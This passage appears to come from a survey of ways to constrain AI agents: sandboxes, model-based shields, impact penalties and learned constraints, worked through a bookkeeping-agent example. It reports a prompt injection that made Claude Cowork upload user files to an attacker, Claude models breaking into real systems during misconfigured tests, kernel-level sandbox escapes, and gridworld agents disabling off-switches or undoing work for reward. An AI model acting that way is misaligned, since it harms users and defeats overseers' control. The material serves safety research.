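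Exceptions can weaken a sandbox in other ways. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox controls whether each command runs inside it, so a tired user can approve a command that then runs without limits. Anthropic made Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, stricter because most of its users can't be expected to understand commands. The first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user's credentials stayed outside, and no program could grant exceptions.

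With that design, the whole product stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the part that directs the agent out of the virtual machine, so that it could still respond to the user after such a failure. The agent's code still runs inside. According to Anthropic, the change made little difference to security because the virtual machine still limits which files and networks that code can reach.

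### Lists of resources

A sandbox still needs lists, but they contain folders, websites and credentials rather than commands. A computer may hold hundreds of thousands of files, but far more commands are possible because each can have many parameters. One entry for a folder also covers every file in it, including files created later. A command's name, however, does not determine its effects, since the same command may be harmless in one folder and destructive in another.

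Users also have to attend to the lists less often than to a stream of approval requests. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, the number of these requests fell by 84%. If real users behave like the testers in Anthropic's study, they would also be more alert when answering the requests that remain. Those requests deserve more care because they can include requests to go beyond the sandbox.

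Developers seem to want limits of this kind. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the responses were requests for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible.

The lists still take work to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A user who keeps running into the limits may turn the sandbox off.

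### What gets through a sandbox

A sandbox's boundaries are coarse. An agent that can change files in a project folder can also ruin them, and the operating system can't distinguish a useful change from a harmful one. Claude Cowork offers finer control, with a choice for each folder of read access, read and write access, or read and write access without deletion. Even without permission to delete, an agent can still replace a correct figure with a wrong one.

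The bookkeeping agent needs to reach the bank to do its job. A sandbox could block every other site, but it would allow a payment to a stranger as readily as one to Hartley Paper, because a list of permitted sites doesn't cover payees. The firm would still need a rule about payees.

An attacker can also misuse a permitted destination. Claude Cowork has to connect to Anthropic's own service to work, so its sandbox permitted that connection. An outside researcher reported that hidden instructions in a user's file could make Claude upload other files to an attacker's account on the same service. Anthropic wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly", even though the data had left the user's computer. The company then began checking which account a connection uses as well as where it goes. It now thinks of permitting a site as permitting everything the site can do.

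Some tools run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox covers commands, but not the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages, which follow separate permission rules. If a user blocks commands from reading a folder, the file-reading tool can still read it unless another rule forbids that. Extensions that start their own programs may run with the user's full access. On Windows, Claude Code's commands run without a sandbox unless the user installs a Linux environment. NVIDIA recommends putting the whole coding application and everything it starts inside the sandbox.

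The boundary itself can have flaws. Many sandboxes share the core of the operating system, called the kernel, with the rest of the computer, so a program that exploits a flaw in the kernel could escape. NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine with a separate kernel for this reason. Anthropic reports that the widely used components of its sandboxes have been dependable, and that the part that failed in the Cowork case was a network filter it built itself.

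A sandbox can also be misconfigured. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. A working block on outside connections would have prevented the break-ins regardless of what the models believed.

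NVIDIA still sees a use for lists of forbidden commands. A correctly configured sandbox should make them redundant, but they might catch a command that a misconfigured one lets through.

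## Shields that compute safe actions from a model

Suppose the owner of the bookkeeping agent sets a daily limit of 1,000 euros on all money leaving the account, and an automatic debit of 300 euros is due tonight. The agent asks to pay a supplier 800 euros before any other money has gone out today. A guard that compares the running total with the limit allows the payment. The debit then takes the total to 1,100 euros, and the guard can't stop it because the debit isn't one of the agent's actions.

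A shield would block the 800 euros and any other amount above 700. It uses a model of the environment to compute which actions leave the agent able to stay safe, which gives it information unavailable to the guards in Schneider's proof. The owner could get the same result with a rule that adds tonight's debit to the total, but would have to work out the debit's effect when writing the rule, whereas a shield computes that effect from the fact that the debit is coming.

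### A game against the environment

Most research on shields concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed computing a shield before the learning starts, using a model of the environment and a safety requirement.

One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank with a valve that the program can open or close. In the model, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out each second. The model gives no probabilities. The requirements are written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. For example, `G(level < 100)` means the level is below 100 litres at every step. The tank must also never run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds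 to limit wear.

Software turns the model and the requirement into a game. In each turn, the environment does something the model allows, such as adding 2 litres to a water tank, and the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if the game reaches an unsafe state. The environment is treated as an opponent so that the result also holds in the worst case.

The software then works backwards from the unsafe states, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, explains:

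1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Mark every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond in a way that leads to a dangerous state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

In symbols, let U be the set of unsafe states and T(s, a) the set of states that could follow action a in state s. The software computes

D₀ = U

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ {s : for every action a, T(s, a) contains a state in Dₖ}

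until two successive sets are the same. In each state that remains, the agent has at least one action that keeps it among the remaining states, whatever the environment does. The shield permits all such actions and no others. The time this takes is proportional to the size of the game.

The game for the water tank has 602 states. Its shield won't open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, a limit that isn't written in the requirement. Up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again, so a tank at 94 litres could reach 100.

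For the bookkeeping agent, a state consists of the day's total so far and whether the debit has arrived. In whole euros, there are 1,001 totals within the limit, and each can occur before or after the debit, which makes 2,002 states. One more state, "over the limit", is unsafe. The first round of step 2 marks the 300 states before the debit with totals from 701 to 1,000, since the debit will push the total over the limit even if the agent pays nothing more. The second round marks no additional states.

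More rounds are needed when one event leads to another. Suppose the bank charges a 15-euro fee after the debit. The first round now marks totals above 700 before the debit, and totals above 985 between the debit and the fee. The second round marks totals from 686 to 700 before the debit, because the debit would take them above 985. The third round marks no new totals, so the agent may pay out at most 685 euros before the debit arrives.

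### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A pre-shield gives the agent a set of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose first, then replaces the action if it is unsafe. A post-shield also works when the agent has no information about it. In one version, the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield carries out the first safe one.

If a post-shield replaced the payment of 800 euros with one of 700, the firm would stay within its limit, but the supplier would receive a part payment that nobody had agreed to. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) let the user choose the replacement. One option they suggest is doing nothing, which would suit the bookkeeping agent better.

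Alshiekh's team tested shields on robots in small grids, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari submarine game Seaquest. The shields for the grids, the car and the tank each took at most two seconds to compute. The car learned faster with a shield and never crashed, whereas without one it was still crashing into walls at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield forced the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the agent's performance.

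A post-shield has to stay on after training. The agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them before they do any harm.

These were small simulations whose rules the researchers knew. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of their approach is that it needs an approximate model. They argue that this need is unavoidable when an action's safety depends on the state of the environment.

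### When every action carries some risk

This kind of shield blocks any action that could lead to harm, however unlikely. If the model includes a tiny chance that the bank will take 1,001 euros by mistake, every state is dangerous and the agent has no safe action.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Let r(a) be the lowest probability of harm that the agent can still achieve after taking action a. The shield permits a if

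δ · r(a) ≤ the smallest r of any available action,

where δ is a number from 0 to 1 that the user chooses. If the safest action carries a 2% risk and δ is 0.5, the shield permits actions with a risk of up to 4%.

They tested this on Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. One maze had about 10⁵⁰ states, because each dot may or may not still be there. The dots don't affect whether a ghost can catch the player, so the shield's model left them out, which reduced it to about 10¹² states. That was still too many to process at once, so they looked only ten steps ahead, treated each ghost separately and worked on pieces of about a million states. The computation for the largest maze took about six hours on a single processor core.

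| Maze | Ghosts | Games won in training, no shield | Games won in training, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to keep the player from being surrounded, although the shield still raised the average score.

A probabilistic shield that judges each action afresh has the same weakness as a payment guard without a running total. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the total risk over four steps may not exceed 10%. Taking a certain risky action once is acceptable if the agent avoids it afterwards. Because the shield doesn't count earlier uses, it permits the action at every step, so the agent can take it every time and exceed the limit.

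Remembering past risks doesn't fully solve the problem. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any probability limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can guarantee the limit without interfering with some agents that already meet it. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms. In each room it can take a harmless action or one that certainly does harm, and the overall probability of harm may not exceed 50%. An agent that does harm in only one room is within the limit, so a shield that blocks the harmful action in either room interferes with an acceptable agent, but a shield that blocks it in neither room lets some agents do harm every time. The shield can't distinguish these agents because it has no information about what an agent would have done in the other room.

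Heck's team therefore settled for shields that guarantee the agent stays within the limit and permit as much as they can. Their method starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through a record of the agent's past choices. It permits each choice if even the riskiest behaviour the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The method can use an existing record or build one during use.

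The table gives their results for a simulated delivery drone whose training had ignored safety, with a limit of 20% on the probability of reaching a forbidden state:

| Shield | Probability of reaching a forbidden state | Share of the agent's choices permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Permits only the safest actions | 0% | 20.7% |
| Limits the added risk of each action | 24.0% | 100% |
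| New method, built during use | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| New method, built from a record | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The shield that limits the added risk of each action, a variant of the one used on Pac-Man, changed nothing here. In a power-management task, it let another agent reach a forbidden state 47.9% of the time, even when the limit was 1%. The new shields stayed within the limits but allowed much less than an unshielded agent would have done. They could check at least several hundred choices per second and needed less than 500 megabytes of extra memory. The models were small, with 15 to about 87,000 states.

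### Masks and nearest safe actions

A pre-shield is often a mask, a list that marks each action as allowed or forbidden. Pranger and Könighofer built a tool that computes masks from a model and passes them to standard learning programs. A mask has four entries for a robot that can move in four directions, but it would have 18 trillion for the original `pay` tool, or about 2.3 terabytes at one bit each. The shield would need such a mask for every state, which would bring back the enumeration it was supposed to avoid.

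For a daily limit, the shield can replace the whole mask with one number, the largest amount the agent may pay. The agent could also fill in the five parameters one at a time, with a separate mask for each. The masks would then have about a million entries in total, nearly all of them for the amount. But if the permitted amount depended on the payee, the shield would have to compute the mask for the amount after the agent chose the payee.

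Some actions are continuous, such as turning a steering wheel by any angle. A post-shield can replace an unsafe angle with the nearest safe one. This is called projection. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions work by Kochdumper and colleagues that does this for physical systems, using geometric shapes to enclose the states a system could reach. Projection works when nearby values have similar effects, so a slightly smaller turn may be a reasonable substitute for the one the agent wanted. It doesn't work for choosing a payee, because payee 1,205 isn't a reasonable substitute for payee 1,204.

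Large sets of actions remain difficult for these shields. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) limits its method to a finite set of actions and to states that are discrete or have only a few dimensions, because its guarantees are currently practical to compute only in those cases. It suggests that an optimisation procedure could eventually replace trying every action.

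### Shields for language-model agents

Researchers also use "shield" for guards on language-model agents, but many of these guards only check rules. *SiLR* (2026) distinguishes reinforcement-learning shields, which need a fixed set of actions and either a model for looking ahead or a backup plan, from work on language-model agents that uses gates, guard agents and rule languages.

*MENTOR* (2026) compares shields for such agents on criteria such as whether an AI model wrote the rules, whether decisions are deterministic and whether the shield can check the order of actions. None of the criteria covers predicting an action's consequences. LeanGuard and NOMOS also check actions against rules without predicting their consequences. Even with a rule on the running total, either could allow the 800-euro payment before the debit, unless somebody had written a rule about debits.

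SiLR describes one exception, Grid-Agent, in which language-model agents control a power grid. Grid-Agent tests their actions in a simulation of the grid and reverses those that make things worse. Engineers have good models of how power flows, so a simulation can predict the effects of an action fairly well. *ProbGuard* (2025), another exception, uses probabilistic prediction to monitor agents.

An experiment in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) put a shield between a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, and its tools. The agent did not reach the prohibited state in any of the 24 shielded runs, half of which included an attacker's instruction. The shield refused an average of 2.4 calls per run with the instruction and 4.6 without it, so most of the refusals blocked harmless work. The sample was too small to show how much of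 the safety was due to the shield.

A general-purpose agent's world is hard to model, because somebody would have to describe how people might answer its emails and what it might find on web pages. The agent also sees only part of that world. The bookkeeping agent, for example, may not know whether the debit has arrived, so a shield would have to allow for both possibilities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* notes that when an agent sees only part of the state, working out how to reach a goal while avoiding danger is EXPTIME-complete, which means no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time. Programs that solve logic problems have still worked well in many practical cases.

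### How the number of states grows

States can multiply in the same way as actions. If the firm sets a monthly limit of 1,000 euros for each of its 40 suppliers, each supplier has 1,001 possible totals, which makes 1,001⁴⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, combinations, too many for any computer to go through. But a payment to one supplier doesn't affect another supplier's total, so the firm can compute 40 separate shields with 1,001 permitted totals each. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) similarly divides a large model into connected parts and processes them in parallel.

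Some requirements also depend on past states. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) studies limits on speed, acceleration and sudden changes in acceleration. It proves that a shield for these may need to remember one, two or three past positions respectively. On a road with 100 positions, that means up to 100, 10,000 or a million histories. The paper's faster method deals with speed first, then considers acceleration only for histories that stay within the speed limit.

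*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best methods can handle billions of states, though real applications may need far more. Pranger and Könighofer's tool handles only small state spaces because it represents each state individually.

As with rules, much depends on how the model describes the situation. A shield that tracked 30 pending debits separately would need over a billion combinations of which debits had arrived, before counting the totals. To enforce a daily limit, it needs only the sum of the debits still to come, but the person who builds the model has to notice this.

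### What someone still has to specify

Suppose the owner wants no money to reach an unapproved account. The owner marks every state in which such an account has received money as unsafe, without having to list which actions are forbidden. The model includes `update_payee` and a standing order that could pay Hartley Paper at any moment. If the agent tries to replace Hartley Paper's account number with a stranger's, the shield refuses, because the order could run before the agent can act again. Without the standing order, the shield would allow the change and refuse the next payment to Hartley Paper.

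Computing safe actions from a model avoids much of the difficulty in premise 3. The shield evaluates each action by the states that could follow it, so an agent can't evade a spending limit by splitting a payment of 800 euros into two of 400. The approach also weakens premise 4, because if the model is correct, the guarantee holds for any agent, however hard it searches for gaps.

But the owner still has to list the approved account numbers, because the shield can't identify unsafe states without them. The shield will also allow the same invoice to be paid twice unless the owner marks that as unsafe. The model must also include every way the account number can change. If it leaves out the imported spreadsheet, the agent can use the spreadsheet to redirect the money. If the model instead lets an outsider change the number at any time, the starting state is already dangerous, and the owner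 has to cancel the standing order before the software can compute a shield.

A program can learn part of the model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates how likely each outcome of an action is while the agent explores. Suppose the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. The cautious shield is safer, but it may prevent the agent from collecting the data that would narrow the range. The method must still be given, in advance, the states that can follow each action, so it can't discover the spreadsheet.

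The shield may also stop protecting the firm when something happens that the model ruled out. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent counts as having won the game once the environment departs from the model, and the shield then permits every action. If an unexpected debit of 50 euros arrived in the morning, such a shield would stop enforcing the daily limit. A list of forbidden actions permits any action it omits, and this shield similarly permits everything after an event the model omits. The owner could have the software refuse all payments after an unexpected event, but that would also block legitimate payments until somebody corrected the model.

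## Impact measures that penalise side effects

Before a shield can be computed, someone has to mark the unsafe states. An impact measure is meant to remove even that requirement. The designer leaves every action open to the agent but subtracts reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent earns a point for every invoice that leaves its queue. It can pay an invoice, delete a disputed one, or delete the supplier's whole record. A blocklist would have to name both kinds of deletion. With an impact measure, the owner doesn't have to name either, because the agent loses points when records disappear. Looking for the nearest unblocked strategy wouldn't help the agent, since it would lose the same number of points if it deleted the record with another tool.

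In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed penalising an AI for any large change it makes to the world, instead of adding ever more safety conditions to its goal. They worried that a very powerful AI told to filter spam might do so by shutting down the internet. With the penalty, it would filter a few more messages and otherwise leave the world alone.

Most versions have the form

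total reward = R(s, a) − λ · d(s′, b).

Here R(s, a) is the reward for doing the task, s′ is the state after action a, and b is a baseline state. The distance d measures how far s′ is from b, and the weight λ sets how large the penalty is for that distance.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples of how heavily the penalty should be weighted. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, so the reward for the omelette should exceed the penalty. An agent crossing a room can walk round a vase, so the penalty for knocking it over should exceed the value of the few seconds saved.

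### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state. An impact measure that uses it penalises the agent for every change, including those that other people cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so the agent took the dish off the belt. A bookkeeping agent with this baseline might try to stop customers from paying the firm.

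A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. Customers would have paid anyway, so the agent is not penalised for their payments. But this baseline can reward the agent for undoing useful work. In another test, the agent earned 50 points for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a conveyor belt. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation at every later step, and the agent put the vase back on the belt after collecting its points.

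The third baseline, called stepwise inaction, is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing for this one step. The agent is penalised for each change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing the change later. The designer then has to allow for delayed effects, because if the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. The software therefore has to simulate what happens next both with and without the action.

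Some undoing is useful, though. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and lets in wind that will knock over a vase unless the door is closed. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, and gets no credit for closing it. One proposed remedy is to return to the second baseline and keep rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done. Lindner and colleagues reply that such a reward might be large enough to make other side effects worthwhile, and that it would give the agent a reason to resist being switched off.

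Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent measured against this baseline would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee spills in the crash too. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but somebody has to work out a safe default like this for each task.

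### Relative reachability

The designer also has to choose how to measure distance from the baseline state. One option is to check whether the agent can still get back to it. But once the agent has broken a vase, it can't, so breaking 99 more adds no penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues instead proposed relative reachability, which counts how many states the agent can no longer reach:

d(s′, b) = (1/N) · Σₓ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s′, x), 0).

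The sum runs over all N states x. In the simplest version, reach(b, x) is 1 if the agent can eventually get from b to x, and 0 if it can't.

A corridor has four squares and a wall at each end. The agent starts on square 2 and a box starts on square 3. The agent can step left, do nothing, or step right, which pushes the box onto square 4. It can't pull the box back. The five possible states are the agent on square 1 or 2 with the box on 3, and the agent on square 1, 2 or 3 with the box on 4.

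The agent can still reach all five states whether it does nothing or steps left, so stepping left has a distance of 0. If it pushes the box, it can no longer reach the two states with the box on square 3, so pushing has a distance of 2/5, or 0.4.

Another version of the measure also counts delays by multiplying reach by a factor such as 0.9 for each step needed to get to a state. The push then has a distance of 0.38. The step to the left has a distance of 0.07, because even a reversible move takes the agent further from some states.

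The exact measure compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical beyond gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaced the states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which may have nothing to do with the task, and the method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue them. Breaking a factory's equipment, for example, makes many different goals harder to achieve, probably including the one that the designer should have specified.

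Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the reward with n auxiliary goals as

R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. ∅ means doing nothing, so Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the stepwise baseline.

Suppose the corridor has three auxiliary goals, each worth one point for every step that begins with the goal met. A point at each step counts 90% as much as a point at the step before, so a goal met at every step from now on is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points.

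| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Step left | Push the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on square 1 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 7.29 |
| Agent on square 3 | 8.10 | 7.29 | 9.00 |
| Box on square 3 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| Average change from doing nothing | 0 | 0.57 | 3.57 |

For example, if the agent does nothing now, it can move left next and earn points for being on square 1 from the third step on. Those points are worth 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1.

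The penalty for pushing the box is therefore about six times the penalty for stepping left. If the push earned one task point, an agent considering only this step would not push the box whenever λ was above 1/3.57, or 0.28.

Without the third goal, the average change is 0.855 for both actions, so the penalty no longer distinguishes a harmless step from an irreversible push.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose somebody is about to switch the agent off. Disabling the switch would leave the agent much better able to pursue almost any goal than doing nothing would. A penalty on losses alone would leave it free to disable the switch.

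### Tests in gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds in 2019, with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals:

| Behaviour to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedging a crate in a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
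| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

In this comparison, relative reachability used the second baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests with AUP's baseline and a penalty on gains. In the tests by Krakovna's team, both measures did well with the stepwise baseline. However, the team chose each penalty's weight in a way an owner could not, by trying eight weights in each test and keeping the one with the best score, which took the unwanted behaviour into account.

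*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Green patterns earn no points, but many are fragile, and a careless agent destroys them. The side-effect score compares where the green cells are at the end with where they would have been without the agent.

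In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained agents on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary goal. Nobody chose it to protect green cells. Software generated it by compressing what an agent saw while moving at random into one number. The table compares AUP with the same learning method without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
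| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Agents given a simpler penalty, on any difference from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in the second and third tasks, but they also earned less reward. In the fourth task, where cells kept changing by themselves, they usually earned none.

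These results are the best evidence that a penalty can reduce harms nobody has named. But AUP still left between a quarter and three quarters of the damage, and the researchers tested the agents in their training environments. Agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than those with fewer, although more goals should have helped, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Agents driven by language models

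Researchers have done little since then to apply impact measures to language-model agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents the closest descendant of AUP. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action.

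Their method also adjusts the weight, λ, during use. With a target of one violation in ten steps, λ might rise by 0.09 after each violation and fall by 0.01 after each clean step. λ stays level on average when violations occur at the target rate.

Overman and Bayati tested this on text adventure games with ethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, while five copies of a smaller model scored its options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In one game, with ten runs of 100 steps each, the results were:

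| Target | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the most ethical option | 0% | 35.0 |

The method also stayed close to its targets in a test on coding tasks. It needs a default action that is always safe, and a person or system that can recognise each violation after it happens. In the games, an AI model recognised violations using the benchmark's list of 13 kinds, so the method still relied on a list of bad things there. Overman and Bayati add that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

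*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a form of AUP as the fourth of five ranked objectives, after deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, and before the task itself. The work is theoretical, and its proofs don't depend on particular auxiliary goals, but anyone who built such an agent would have to supply some.

Other recent work on side effects relies on permissions or judgement instead of a distance. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, since superseded, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agent made a change that the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs in which it achieved the user's goal. To measure this, the researchers listed the changes each task allowed, in effect writing an allowlist for every task.

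*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a scoring system that checks separately for unrequested side effects, such as extra items in a shopping cart, and weights them by seriousness. The check is separate because a scoring guide written in advance can't list everything that might go wrong.

A simpler method, related to relative reachability, is to block actions that are hard to undo. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions a system called POLAR that does this. A common standard also lets tool providers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but these labels are advisory.

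### No safe weight

Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a penalty weight so high that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI becomes useful. They warned that the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent can take only one of two actions today. Paying an invoice earns 1 point and has an impact of 2. Deleting a supplier's record earns 3 points, because it clears three disputed invoices, and has an impact of 5. As the owner lowers λ, deletion becomes better than doing nothing once λ falls below 0.6. Payment becomes better than doing nothing only below 0.5, where deletion still scores higher, so the agent doesn't pay the invoice at any value of λ.

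Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is to cap the task reward at a level the agent can reach fairly easily. If the agent can earn at most 1 point a day, deletion scores 1 − 5λ and payment scores 1 − 2λ, so the agent pays the invoice at any weight λ between 0 and 0.5. The cap works here only because deletion has a larger impact than payment.

Gradually lowering the penalty weight seemed to work in the 2019 gridworlds. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving when the weight was too high.

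### Small effects that add up

A single agent can't avoid these penalties by splitting a large change into small ones. If doing nothing leaves its abilities unchanged, the penalties for the small changes add up to at least the penalty for the large one, ignoring any discount on later steps.

If 40 agents each make a small change, each receives only a small penalty, however large the combined effect. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but they call this a patch and don't claim that it solves the general problem.

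They also show how such indifference could be used to produce a large effect on purpose. Two AIs each calculate one coordinate for a laser meant to deflect an asteroid. Each assumes that the other is switched off, in which case the laser would miss and its own answer would have little effect. Because both are in fact switched on, the laser gets both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

### Wanted and unwanted impact

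Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and loses points for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the penalty per kilogram doesn't help, because it is the same for poison and oxygen.

The designer could give poison a higher penalty, or choose auxiliary goals that poison would make harder to achieve. Lindner and colleagues accept that AUP allows this, but the designer then has to decide which effects matter, which the impact measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

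Armstrong and Levinstein would instead exempt the intended output from the penalty. For the bookkeeping agent, the owner could exempt payments to the 40 suppliers, which is again an allowlist.

### Small changes that do great harm

Almost any action changes the world a little, and some of those changes grow. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, whose vote then decides a close election. They don't want to count this as a large impact, because nobody could have predicted the result. They therefore suggest comparing the probabilities of broad outcomes when the AI is switched on with those when it is switched off.

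The outcomes would come from millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. None of these has to be worth protecting. The hope is that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing some of them.

An impact measure might give little or no penalty to a bookkeeping agent that emails the firm's bank password to a stranger. The email adds one message, but every record is intact and the agent can still do everything it could do before. Moving 10,000 old invoices into a new folder changes far more and harms nobody.

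The penalty for the email would be large only if the software predicted that the stranger would use the password, and if the distance measure or the auxiliary goals covered the money in the account. With the stepwise baseline, a theft the software failed to predict would never add to the penalty, because at the step when the money was taken, the theft would happen whether or not the agent acted.

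Even a correct prediction may not be enough if the loss falls on someone else. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP protects the agent's own options. If the stranger used the password to read the suppliers' bank details and stole their money, the agent could still pursue its auxiliary goals as well as before, unless the owner had included one about the suppliers' money.

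## Constraints learned from data

Suppose a bookkeeper paid the firm's bills for years before the agent took over. The old records don't list what was forbidden, but they show which payments the bookkeeper avoided. Inverse constraint learning is a way of inferring prohibitions from such records.

### Avoiding what would have paid

People have no reason to take most possible actions, so an avoided action suggests a prohibition only if taking it would have benefited them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a calculation. They assume that the reward for each course of action is known, and that people choose a course with a probability proportional to e^R, where R is its reward. People are therefore more likely to choose better courses, but they sometimes choose worse ones.

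Suppose the bookkeeper could settle a bill in three ways, with rewards that mostly reflect speed:

| Way of paying | Reward | Expected share if nothing is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Today, from the payroll account | 2 | 72% |
| Tomorrow, from the main account | 1 | 27% |
| By cheque | −2 | 1% |

All 20 bills in the records were paid from the main account. If the bookkeeper had been free to use the payroll account, the chance of never using it would be about 8 in a trillion, so the program infers that it is forbidden. With the payroll account ruled out, cheques should make up about 5% of payments. The chance of seeing none in 20 is 38%, so the program draws no conclusion about cheques.

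With 100 bills and no cheques, that chance falls to 0.8%, and the program might infer that cheques are forbidden too. But the bookkeeper may just have disliked writing cheques, a preference the reward didn't include.

A ban on everything that doesn't appear in a set of records is the constraint that best explains them. For the firm, that would be an allowlist of past payments. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple constraint at a time, on a single place, action or feature, and stopping when the next one explains little more. They don't search through all combinations, because their number grows exponentially.

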